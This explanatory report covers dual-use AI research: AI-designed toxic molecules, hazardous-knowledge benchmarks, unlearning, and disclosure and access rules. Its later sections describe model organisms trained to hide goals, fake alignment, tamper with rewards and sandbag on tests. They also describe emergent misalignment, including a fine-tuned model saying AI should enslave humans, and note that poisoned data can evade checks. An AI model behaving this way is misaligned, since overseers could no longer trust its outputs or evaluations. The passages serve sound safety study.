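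In Bostrom's terms, the authors released an idea hazard and withheld a data hazard, the list of molecules. Ekins conceded to Radiolab that the article had already told people "how to do it", so keeping the list secret did little to stop anyone able to repeat the experiment. It did more to stop a skilled chemist who could not run such software. It also prevented government scientists who work on detection and antidotes from checking the list against what they already knew how to handle. But sharing the list with a government would have carried risks too, because a government has the chemists to make such molecules and any extra copy of the file could be stolen.

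### The safeguards they proposed

The researchers wanted developers to control access to models like MegaSyn. One proposal would put users on a waiting list while someone checked their credentials. Another would keep the model on the developer's own computers and let people send requests through a programming interface. Ekins told Scientific American that such an interface could return only molecules with low predicted toxicity, and could limit who used it and how many molecules they generated at once.

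Such controls could stop an outsider from misusing someone else's finished tool. They would not have affected Ekins and Urbina, who controlled MegaSyn, and would not affect a competent group that built its own tool. They also have a drawback for universities, because academics who write drug-discovery software generally want it freely available, as Lisa Jarvis noted in a column in The Japan Times (2022). Connor Coley, a professor at MIT, had suggested a compromise for some models: anyone could use the model but not change its code. A chemist with a standard problem would keep most of the benefit, but a doctoral student who wanted to adapt the model to a neglected disease would need permission.

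King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) lists the paper's other recommendations, including discussion at major scientific conferences, a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes, and statements of broader impact in applications to funders and review boards. The paper also recommends that universities do more to train science students, particularly those in computing, in ethics so that they learn early in their careers how people might misuse AI.

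They also noted that many companies will make a molecule to order and do little to check what it is. If making a weapon is much harder than designing one, as the paper's critics argue, then checks on those companies might achieve more than limits on software.

### The case for and against publishing

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, found the paper a little too alarmist. She told Radiolab that scientists in past programmes often tried and failed to make known agents slightly more harmful, and that producing a molecule that exists only on a computer is even harder. She compared the list of molecules to the ingredients of an elaborate cake that only a superb chef with a full kitchen could make. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe doubted that anyone would bother to make new nerve agents, since existing ones are deadly enough.

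The computational scientist von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agreed that people could misuse this kind of software, but thought everyone who worked with it already knew that. He expected virtually all of the 40,000 molecules to be useless in practice. Ekins had worried that doctors would have no treatment for weapons nobody knew existed. Von Csefalvay replied that existing antidotes should work against new nerve agents, and that a new agent would not necessarily escape detection.

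If these critics are right, the paper revealed less than its authors feared, because specialists already had the idea and amateurs could not use it. The publicity might matter more to a state or a wealthy group that employed good chemists but had never thought of using software in this way. *Wired*, *The Economist*, *The Washington Post* and other outlets covered the paper. This risk fits Bostrom's term "attention hazard" better than his "idea hazard", because the journalists were publicising something that people in the field already knew.

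Lowe's argument also applies only to people who want a weapon. Jarvis pointed out that criminals could use the same kind of model to look for new illicit drugs, and they would have a commercial reason to prefer a substance that is hard to detect. Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up work on a weapon, even if most of the labour came later.

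Von Csefalvay's main worry about the publicity was that it would lead to rules that hindered honest researchers and did nothing to stop a determined adversary, who would not be deterred by access controls or ethics lectures. This objection is fair against access controls but less persuasive against the lectures, which the authors meant for people like themselves, who had spent decades in the field without considering misuse.

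Ben Ouagrham-Gormley likewise thought regulation would be premature until somebody showed that the technology could readily help people develop weapons. But showing this directly would mean making and testing the molecules, which no responsible scientist would do. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience told the National Academies workshop in 2025 that AI-designed proteins present the same difficulty, because researchers cannot make them in a laboratory to find out "if they're excellent weapons". Both sides therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the history of weapons programmes and the success rate of computer-designed drugs.

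The paper did get the attention its authors wanted. Lentzos hoped the work would lead to policy, and the White House briefing shows that officials took it seriously, although it doesn't show that the work made anyone safer. A confidential report to governments would have reached those officials with less publicity, but it would not have reached the developers of drug-discovery software, who work at companies and universities in many countries and whose habits the authors most wanted to change. That is a good reason for publishing the warning, though it could have included less detail about the experiment.

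### Assessments in 2025 and 2026

The critics in 2022 based their argument on the difficulty of laboratory work, but AI systems have since become more useful for that work. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 still described substantial uncertainty about how much this raises real-world risk, because practical barriers to making an effective weapon remain.

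Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, have less confidence in those barriers. They dispute the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually gain by doing rather than reading. Their subject is biological weapons, but one of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case suggests that one determined person can do difficult chemistry. But explosives are old and well understood, whereas someone working from MegaSyn's list would not know whether a new molecule could be made or what it would do.

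The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the international ban, set up a working group on AI. Slides from the OPCW (2026) list the group's questions, which include the risks and signs of misuse and how the organisation could use AI itself. The group's final report came out in March 2026. In *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a commentary on the report, osint4cbrne describes its main message as optimistic: AI can help inspectors go through countries' declarations and corroborate reports of attacks. osint4cbrne also complains that safety tests of the most advanced AI systems measure biological risk in detail but mostly neglect chemical weapons. If that is right, the uncertainty about the risk from chemical weapons persists partly because few people have tried to measure it.

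A speaker from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, told the National Academies workshop that most computational tools in biology do not pose a high risk. Another participant argued that researchers do not need certainty to take precautions, and that a 50% chance of something highly dangerous among a set of candidates would be enough. By that standard the company was right to restrict access to its list, even if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that most attempts to use it would fail.

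### Why no committee looked at it

No committee had to approve the experiment, because it fell outside the remit of both institutional review boards and biosafety committees. The National Academies noted that American policies on dual-use research mainly covered laboratories where people handle biological materials. The researchers wrote that considering misuse was "not even required for machine learning research".

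*A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up letter by the same four authors, lists an NIH grant, but the conditions on federal funding did not require a review of work like this. A university team would have faced the same gaps in oversight. The first formal outside check was the journal's peer review, which took place after the list existed. The White House asked how the company was storing the file only after the article was out. Ekins decided on his own authority whether the United States government could see it.

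In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sam Weiss Evans blames a system built around lists of known pathogens and threats. He argues that new dangers are most likely to appear in the fields that get the least security attention, and that this one came to light only because somebody happened to invite the company to a conference. He wants scientists and funders to consider security throughout a project. His examples include the US Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute, which has security and ethics experts help review proposals, and iGEM, a synthetic biology competition that trains 6,000 students a year to think about the social setting of their designs.

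Review of proposals would probably have missed this experiment, as would the impact statements that the authors recommended for grant applications, because Urbina started the run one evening without having to apply for anything. Training could have had more effect, because it reaches the person running the model. So could a simple rule that staff must consult a named colleague before deliberately using a model to seek harmful results. That might have taken Ekins and Urbina an hour, although the colleague might well have approved, since the request for the talk had come from a government laboratory that protects people against such weapons.

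## Tests of hazardous knowledge and who may run them

People who argued about MegaSyn had only indirect evidence of how much the software would help someone who wanted a weapon. Researchers can examine a language model more directly by asking it questions. But to test whether it knows how to cause mass harm, they need a list of questions on that subject and a key with the right answers, and a good enough list would itself help an attacker. Other scientists need the same list to repeat the test, check the key for mistakes or compare two defences by the same standard.

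Test writers have dealt with this in two main ways. Some publish questions about knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge. Others keep their questions private and publish the scores.

### A public test of nearby knowledge

In early 2024, AI companies mostly tested for hazardous knowledge in private. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argued that this held back outside research on remedies, and that each private test covered only a few routes to harm. They released 4,157 multiple-choice questions (2,225 on computer security, 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry), which had cost more than $200,000 to develop. Later papers give 3,668 for the released set. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses will score about 25%. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A proxy is something researchers measure because it tends to go along with what they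 can't measure directly.

Academics and technical consultants first worked out how an attacker might use a language model at each stage of an attack, then wrote questions that the attacker might need to answer. They left out the most hazardous knowledge and asked about its precursors, neighbours and components instead. In the same way, someone could test for skill in forging a famous painting, without writing a forger's manual, by asking how chemists analyse old pigments (a precursor), how students copy a minor work by the same artist (a neighbour) and how canvas ages (a component).

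At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two more experts searched each biology and chemistry question for sensitive material. Lawyers then checked the questions against American export controls, including the arms export rules that Joseph Meyer had cited against cryptographers in 1977.

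The team kept 122 biology questions private because they were too sensitive to publish. Two open-weight models scored about the same on these as on the published questions, which suggests that the milder questions can stand in for the more hazardous ones. But both sets are multiple-choice, so the comparison can't show that either predicts what a person could do in a laboratory.

Publishing a test can also make its scores less reliable. Once the questions are online, a developer may train a model on them, by accident or on purpose, and the score will rise even if the model has become no more capable. Tests also become less useful as models improve, because a test no longer helps distinguish strong models when most of them match or beat experts. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found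 that several had reached that level on the biology part of WMDP.

### Removing the knowledge from a model

Li and colleagues also wanted their questions to help with unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Companies usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who gets past the refusal can still obtain the knowledge. Unlearning would prevent this if it really removed the knowledge from the model.

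Their method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The researchers gave the original model two prompts, one describing it as a novice in a field and the other as an expert, and subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. The result is a direction that leads from expertise towards ignorance. They then retrained the model to make this total as small as possible:

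L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The first term, L_forget, is the squared distance between the model's new activations on hazardous text and its original activations shifted in the novice direction. Minimising it pushes the model towards a novice's understanding of that text. The second term, L_retain, is the squared distance between the new and original activations on ordinary text from Wikipedia, so it penalises changes to the model's other knowledge. The number α sets the weight of L_retain.

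The accuracy of Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters, fell from 76.3% to 30.9% on the biology questions and from 45.8% to 29.2% on the computer security questions. The lower scores are close to what guessing would produce. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell much less, from 72.9% to 69.0%. But the method was not very precise. A smaller model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. The team did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss.

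CUT does not stop people from teaching the knowledge back to an open-weight model, so it suits a company that keeps the model on its own computers. Li and colleagues suggested that such a company could give everyday users the altered model and give approved virologists or security professionals the original. They published their questions, code and models, so anyone can check the results or try to improve on them, whereas a private test would have limited this to people its owner trusts.

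### A private test of laboratory skill

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025, is one such private test. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, describes it as 322 questions about practical work in virology laboratories, with a focus on experiments that have gone wrong. Many questions include an image. The test calls for tacit knowledge, which many sceptics see as the main barrier to misuse. Like Li and colleagues, SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material, but it also kept the questions from the public. Major AI companies share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to an Anthropic document quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*.

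The questions are hard even for specialists. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. Their scores were low partly because an answer earns credit only if it includes every correct option and no wrong one. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model when the test appeared, scored about twice as high as the experts.

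Later models have scored higher. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which outscored every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done so. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a slightly higher score for OpenAI's next model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' abilities and risks, gives an even higher score.

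| Who took the test | Date | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 2025 | 22.1% | Epoch AI |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% | TakeOverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% | Anthropic |

These scores are clearly rising, but small differences between them mean little. When Anthropic updated the software it uses to run the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. The company did not consider the changes meaningful. Developers also don't all use the same questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the test with 279 questions, of which the developer used only the 107 that need no images.

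An outsider who cannot see the questions is unlikely to work out which of these differences matter. SecureBio has partly solved this problem by running models from nine companies under identical settings and publishing the scores on a public dashboard. Readers can now compare models fairly, but they still have to take SecureBio's word that the questions are sound and the answer key is right.

The test has also become less useful as a warning. Anthropic calls a score notable if it reaches the experts' average, and its models passed that mark long ago. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. Anthropic's assessment now depends on whether a model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers, which a troubleshooting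 test can't determine.

### How a proxy can mislead

Suppose a puzzle club keeps a locked wooden box for its annual contest and worries that AI systems will help beginners open it. The members don't want to publish questions about the box itself, so they write 100 questions about puzzle boxes in general. System A answers 90 correctly and System B answers 30. The club bans any system that scores above 70, so it bans A and allows B.

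One member then recruits 150 beginners and has 50 try the box alone, 50 with A and 50 with B. Four people open it alone (8%), five with A (10%) and 20 with B (40%), so the uplift is two percentage points from A and 32 from B. A can recite the history of puzzle boxes and name every mechanism, but it is no help when the last catch sticks. B can give little history, but it can suggest what to press next from a photograph of the half-open box. The test missed this ability because none of its 100 questions included a photograph. It overstated the risk from A and understated the risk from B, which led the club to ban A instead of B.

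Li and colleagues expected the test to overstate a model's danger more often than it understated it. They thought a model with a low score probably lacked the knowledge to help an attacker, whereas one with a high score might still be unable to combine what it knew into a working plan. That view was reasonable for a chatbot answering from memory, but it is less reliable for a system that can search the web or operate specialised software, because it can look up what it doesn't know.

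Anthropic has run into both errors. One of its tests, written by SecureBio, measures whether a model can get round DNA manufacturers' checks on orders. The automatic scoring could reject some answers that might work and pass others that would not, and the company plans to stop using the test. The VCT result also looks less alarming when compared with the judgement of people who worked with Mythos 5.1. Biology experts gave its uplift a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Reviewers found that it presented guesses as figures and got some quantities wrong by as much as a factor of ten. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of these mistakes, so a beginner might gain less from it than the VCT score suggests.

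Another of Anthropic's exercises tested defence instead of attack. Five teams, each pairing biologists with skilled AI users, planned how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Independent graders could not reliably tell the general biologists' plans from the plant specialists', and seven of nine participants thought they could not have done the task without the model. The exercise gave good evidence that AI can make up for missing expertise, without requiring anyone to design a weapon. But five teams is a very small sample, and asking participants how they would have done without the model is a weak substitute for testing them without it.

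Testers have been moving from quizzes to realistic tasks. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe how SecureBio's work has shifted from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Realistic tasks measure the risk better, but they are harder to publish because they more closely resemble the harmful activity itself.

### Choosing what to test for

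A test can mislead because its writers asked about the wrong things. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) reviewed what 12 AI developers had published by March 2024 about how they tested for biological risks. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had described their approach in detail, and neither had released its questions. Six of the others had published nothing. The companies had no common view of what to measure or what score should worry them.

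Pannu and colleagues propose building on what biologists have learned from decades of debate over dual-use research. The tests would cover a few capabilities of concern taken from the United States policy on dual-use research of concern. Examples include making a pathogen more harmful, helping it spread or escape immunity, and re-creating one that has died out.

They prefer capabilities to lists of dangerous pathogens because biologists now combine parts of different organisms, and a list can't include an organism that nobody has made yet. A list can also make people feel safer than they are. They also don't want tests to measure only whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning". Such tests would leave out accidents and make little sense for a model that designs proteins or genomes and doesn't hold conversations. They would give priority to harms on the scale of a pandemic, since testing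 for every possible misuse of biology would be impossible and would hold back too much useful science.

The proposal partly answers Sam Weiss Evans's complaint, in his essay on MegaSyn, that oversight relies too much on lists of known threats. But it still relies on a list of capabilities drawn from past policy, and Pannu and colleagues accept that this list will probably miss some risks that arise when people combine several AI tools. SecureBio uses both approaches. Its virology test covers general laboratory methods, and a companion test covers the pathogens that experts consider most open to misuse.

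Each capability also needs a threshold, set in advance, and an agreed response if a model crosses it. Without a threshold, a company can decide after seeing an unwelcome result that it is acceptable. Because the tests are secret, Pannu and colleagues suggest a secure private system for AI developers to share them with one another and with governments. This would help companies agree on a standard, but the system as described would not include university groups that test models without building any.

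### Reporting a dangerous finding to the government

A researcher who discovers a dangerous capability has to decide whom to tell. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that Congress name a coordinator within the United States government to receive such reports. The finder might work for a company or independently. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", such as agencies responsible for public health or computer security, to give them as much time as possible to prepare before the public learned of the capability. The proposal is modelled on coordinated disclosure in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before anyone else.

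In one of two hypothetical cases, a company finds before release that its model is good at attacking computers. It tells the coordinator, and the company and the government use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure. In the other, someone improves a freely available biological design tool in a way that would help people design pathogens. There is nothing to patch in this second case, so reporting the improvement mainly lets the government follow progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

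Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought current definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A company afraid of liability might overwhelm the coordinator by reporting everything, while one that doubted its legal protection might report too little. The scheme was also meant to build on a reporting requirement that President Biden imposed by executive order in 2023, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

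Such a coordinator would have given Ekins and Urbina someone to consult before they spoke at a conference, though Ekins would still have been reluctant to let a government have the list of molecules. Defenders often need to know only that a capability exists and roughly how strong it is, so a scheme could let finders withhold the method, and would probably receive more reports if it did. O'Brien and colleagues also ask AI companies to set up clear procedures for hearing from independent researchers, who may fear losing their access if they make a report.

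### Protecting outside researchers

An academic who checks whether a model will answer dangerous questions has to ask those questions, which can look like an attack to the company. Researchers therefore have reason to fear that the company will suspend their accounts. Shayne Longpre and colleagues described this problem in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A suspension can end a line of research, so the risk of one may deter many people. Companies said they supported independent research, but did not make clear when it would break their rules. OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, yet many researchers were still cautious about testing its models. After an artist showed that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", the company added penalties for such research to its terms, including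 suspension and legal action.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to protect people who tested their systems in good faith and followed rules on disclosing what they found. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Some companies already protected research on computer security in this way, but not research on other failings, such as bias or harmful answers. To keep attackers from posing as researchers, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for people, or offer an independent appeal to anyone it suspended.

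The proposal works best when the worst outcome of a test is an embarrassing answer. If someone posing as a researcher persuades a model to reveal how to make a weapon, they still have that information after the company withdraws their protection. A company therefore has good reason to check people before they test the most hazardous topics. That reason doesn't apply to tests for copyright or bias, and a company that requires prior approval for all tests can choose who gets to criticize it.

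In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, company programmes that accept reports on a broad range of problems and protect the people who send them, and a shared centre to pass reports on. The centre matters because many models share weaknesses, so a researcher who tells only one company may leave the others exposed.

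Companies have since adopted parts of this. Anthropic lists a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, among its protections against biological misuse. But a bounty rewards people for finding what the company has asked them to look for, and doesn't commit the company to taking no action against them if they publish unwelcome findings.

Companies also give chosen testers much better access than the public. For SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI turned off its biological content filters and supplied a variant that does not refuse. That variant set a record on a test of evading the checks on DNA orders, although the method it found would be inconvenient in practice. The version OpenAI planned to release refused the task. An academic with an ordinary account would have seen only the refusals and might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

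SecureBio had the GPT-5.5 versions for only a week. It chose its own methods and follows published principles for independent assessment, but it could test the unreleased models only because OpenAI let it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company can make the model more cautious on a wider range of dual-use topics for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Researchers without an invitation could plausibly be flagged for asking hazardous questions, and they would then be testing a more cautious model than other people use.

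### Who gets the restricted models in 2026

Anthropic sells one of its strongest models in two forms. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, with safeguards that block hazardous work in biology and computer security. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, and only people and organisations the company has vetted may use it directly. Biologists apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program. As of September 2026, the company planned to open a similar route for computer security soon.

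Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why. The company judged that the earlier Fable 5 could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Harmful requests are also hard to tell from useful ones. Scientists have to grow a virus to make a live vaccine against it, for example, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from snake venom. A skilled attacker can therefore present dangerous work as ordinary research. Waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months for users who had no biology questions.

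Anthropic knew that this would frustrate honest biologists. In August 2026 it cut diverted biology requests by about 85%, which mostly helped people with questions about their health, coursework or clinical practice. Professional virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. *Expanding support for scientists* confirms that biology and chemistry researchers would have to keep using the company's weaker Opus models for the time being, while it set up a programme with the United States government to give life scientists access to Mythos. The company had already enrolled the first participants.

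OpenAI has also released models in stages, starting with a limited set of trusted organisations for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Next Web (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users would get Astra within days, and such a short head start gives trusted users little time to prepare defences. The vetting for Mythos has a more lasting effect on research, because a laboratory that wants to check another's results needs the same access.

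Researchers also need to know which model has answered them. A commentary, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, recounts that Anthropic at first planned to alter some requests about developing advanced AI models without telling the user, to make Fable 5 less helpful with them. Within 48 hours of a strong public reaction, the company switched to visibly passing such requests to a weaker model. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists the revision. Hidden changes might have protected the company's secrets better, but they would have invalidated any outside test they affected, because the tester would have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as the model's best.

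Governments can also cut off access. According to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), the United States government had Fable 5 switched off in June 2026 and allowed its return about three weeks later. Turner reported in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that Anthropic was preparing to restore access worldwide after the government lifted export controls. A university group testing the model at the time would have had to stop, whatever its arrangement with the company.

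## Models misaligned on purpose, and rules for withholding alignment research

A university group without access to a company's restricted model can still make a faulty model. This is common in AI alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to keep a system's goals and behaviour acceptable to people. The faults that most worry alignment researchers, such as a hidden aim, are hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows which models have them. So they fine-tune a normal model, training it further on a small set of examples, until it has the fault they want to study. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the mice that biologists breed to have a particular disease. Because they know which fault they planted, they can check whether a test detects it and whether a treatment removes it.

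*AuditBench* (2026) lists earlier model organisms that behave badly only when they see a trigger, fake good behaviour, tamper with their own rewards or deliberately do poorly on capability evaluations. In one exercise, three of four teams found the hidden objective of a model they were given. In another, testers who could only converse with the models could not identify which ones were underperforming on purpose. A model that reveals its faults when asked is a poor test, so researchers also train some models to conceal them. This makes the exercise more realistic, but it also means building deceptive models.

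A badly made model organism can mislead people about which tests work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models that followed hidden rules for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The original training had also made the models worse at ordinary conversation, so the team retrained them with a gentler method. One common tool for reading a model's internal activity then got better at recovering the hidden rules, and it improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Researchers who had tried the tool only on the damaged models might have underrated it. The team could make this comparison because the original models were public.

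### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described the best-known planted fault. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answers contained security weaknesses and did not warn the user. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the paper's later publication in *Nature*, the altered model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. For instance, when asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team called this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment" and also found it in other models, including an open-weight one from Alibaba. The team selected the questions behind the 20% figure, so it is not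 an estimate of how often ordinary conversations would go wrong.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in control models trained on secure code, or in those trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second result suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered as well as its flaws.

Betley's team released its training data and test questions. These would give little help to anyone who wanted a malicious model, because they could train an open-weight model on malicious text instead. Redaction would also have achieved little, since the surprising part was the idea, which can be stated in one sentence. The more plausible misuse is poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into someone else's training data.

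### What other researchers found

OpenAI soon reproduced the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Wrong advice in any one subject led to broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. The team also found a pattern of internal activity it called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the altered models. A model that had learned to write insecure code passed the tests again after training on about 200 harmless examples.

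Other groups extended the work to models whose internals they could inspect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) recounts that researchers found similar internal patterns in separately trained models and could use them to suppress the bad behaviour across models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open-weight models. They raised the rate of misaligned answers in normal models to as much as 62% by strengthening individual patterns. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with those patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the models had learned what a villain is like before fine-tuning.

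Some later work undermined the earlier results. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) used the original dataset to test three common remedies: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and presenting the bad behaviour as acceptable during training. All three made models look better on the standard questions, but the misalignment came back when the team reworded the questions to resemble the training material. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures of up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the questions contained programming cues, the model trained on the 90% mixture did so 25% of the time. Misalignment also persisted in models trained on 10,000 good examples after the bad ones, so OpenAI's quick repair may have been less complete than it looked.

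The same study corrected the result of one of the original controls. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, became significantly misaligned after training on the educational version of the insecure code, but only when the questions contained cues from that training. The first paper did not detect this because its questions contained no such cues.

The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment, and at first a few good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately. Much of that apparent improvement depended on differences in answer length in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. The researchers concluded that the effect is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied.

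This exchange is a strong argument for releasing the data. Anthropic has trained its own models with the third remedy, presenting bad behaviour as acceptable, so a hidden weakness in it could affect products that people use. The finding about mixtures could also encourage someone to poison training data, since it suggests that diluted bad examples may get past standard tests. But developers can respond by adding the right cues to their tests.

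### Safety research that makes models more capable

Alignment research can create a hazard even if nobody misuses it, because a method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable. Training on human feedback, for example, began partly as alignment research and helped turn language models into popular commercial chatbots. People who think AI is advancing too quickly to control consider this kind of progress harmful.

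In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire. They want researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, so a gain in safety counts for less if it comes with a large gain in capability. They also provide a worksheet for researchers to assess the risks of their own papers.

Suppose a cooking assistant gives unsafe food-storage advice on 30 of 100 test questions and solves 50 of 100 general puzzles. Method A reduces the unsafe answers to 20 and raises the puzzle score to 51. Method B reduces them to 18 and raises the puzzle score to 65. B is better on safety alone, since it removes 12 unsafe answers and A removes 10. But B also adds 15 points of general ability, while A adds only one.

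To compare A and B, we need to know how much safer assistants become just by getting more capable. Suppose that, across the assistants already on sale, each extra point on the puzzles goes with 0.8 fewer unsafe answers. B gained 15 points, so we would expect 12 fewer unsafe answers, which is what it achieved. A gained one point, so we would expect about one fewer, but it achieved 10 fewer. By this test, A is the better safety method, and B's improvement is mostly ordinary progress.

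Safety and general capability are often hard to separate in practice. An assistant that knows more about bacteria will give safer advice about leftovers and will also be more useful to a biologist. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety tests with general capabilities across dozens of models and found that many of the tests correlated highly with both capability and the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. The paper proposes defining safety research as work on goals that researchers can separate empirically from general progress. That would make the label more accurate, but it would exclude some useful work, such as general improvements that help a model prevent food poisoning.

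The calculation also depends on which abilities the puzzles measure, and it counts only effects that have already appeared. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that it is simplistic to require all safety work to reduce risk directly, because the culture of a field and the cost of safety features matter too. A new way to inspect models might score zero on both measures today and still help people build much safer or much more capable systems in ten years. The test is therefore much more useful for comparing finished methods like A and B than for deciding whether to publish an early idea.

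### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, worked mostly on early ideas of this sort. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. AI researchers routinely post papers online before peer review, and in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called the policy the most extreme reaction to dangerous research it had seen.

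MIRI was trying to clarify basic concepts, such as what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal, and it could not tell which insights would also speed up AI. Soares gave interval arithmetic as an example of the kind of insight that would be safe to share, because it tracks the possible error in a calculation but does not make computers faster. His other example was probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern image recognition, although nobody could have foreseen that when the theory was new. MIRI thought its own work might turn out like either, and that finding out could take years.

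MIRI also withheld research because its researchers had been avoiding lines of thought whose consequences they had not yet worked through. They reported thinking more freely in meetings where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. By their account, the expectation of publishing had inhibited their research, an effect that defenders of academic freedom usually worry secrecy will have. But the evidence consists of the researchers' own impressions, and discussing ideas privately early in a project does not require keeping the results private for years.

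MIRI expected secrecy to cause substantial problems, including difficulty in recruiting, raising money and getting useful criticism from outsiders, but it thought few people would miss its half-formed ideas. This last argument partly weakens the case for secrecy, because ideas too confused to help other safety researchers would probably not help people building AI systems either. MIRI could reply that there are far more builders than safety researchers, so one of them might eventually find a use for the ideas.

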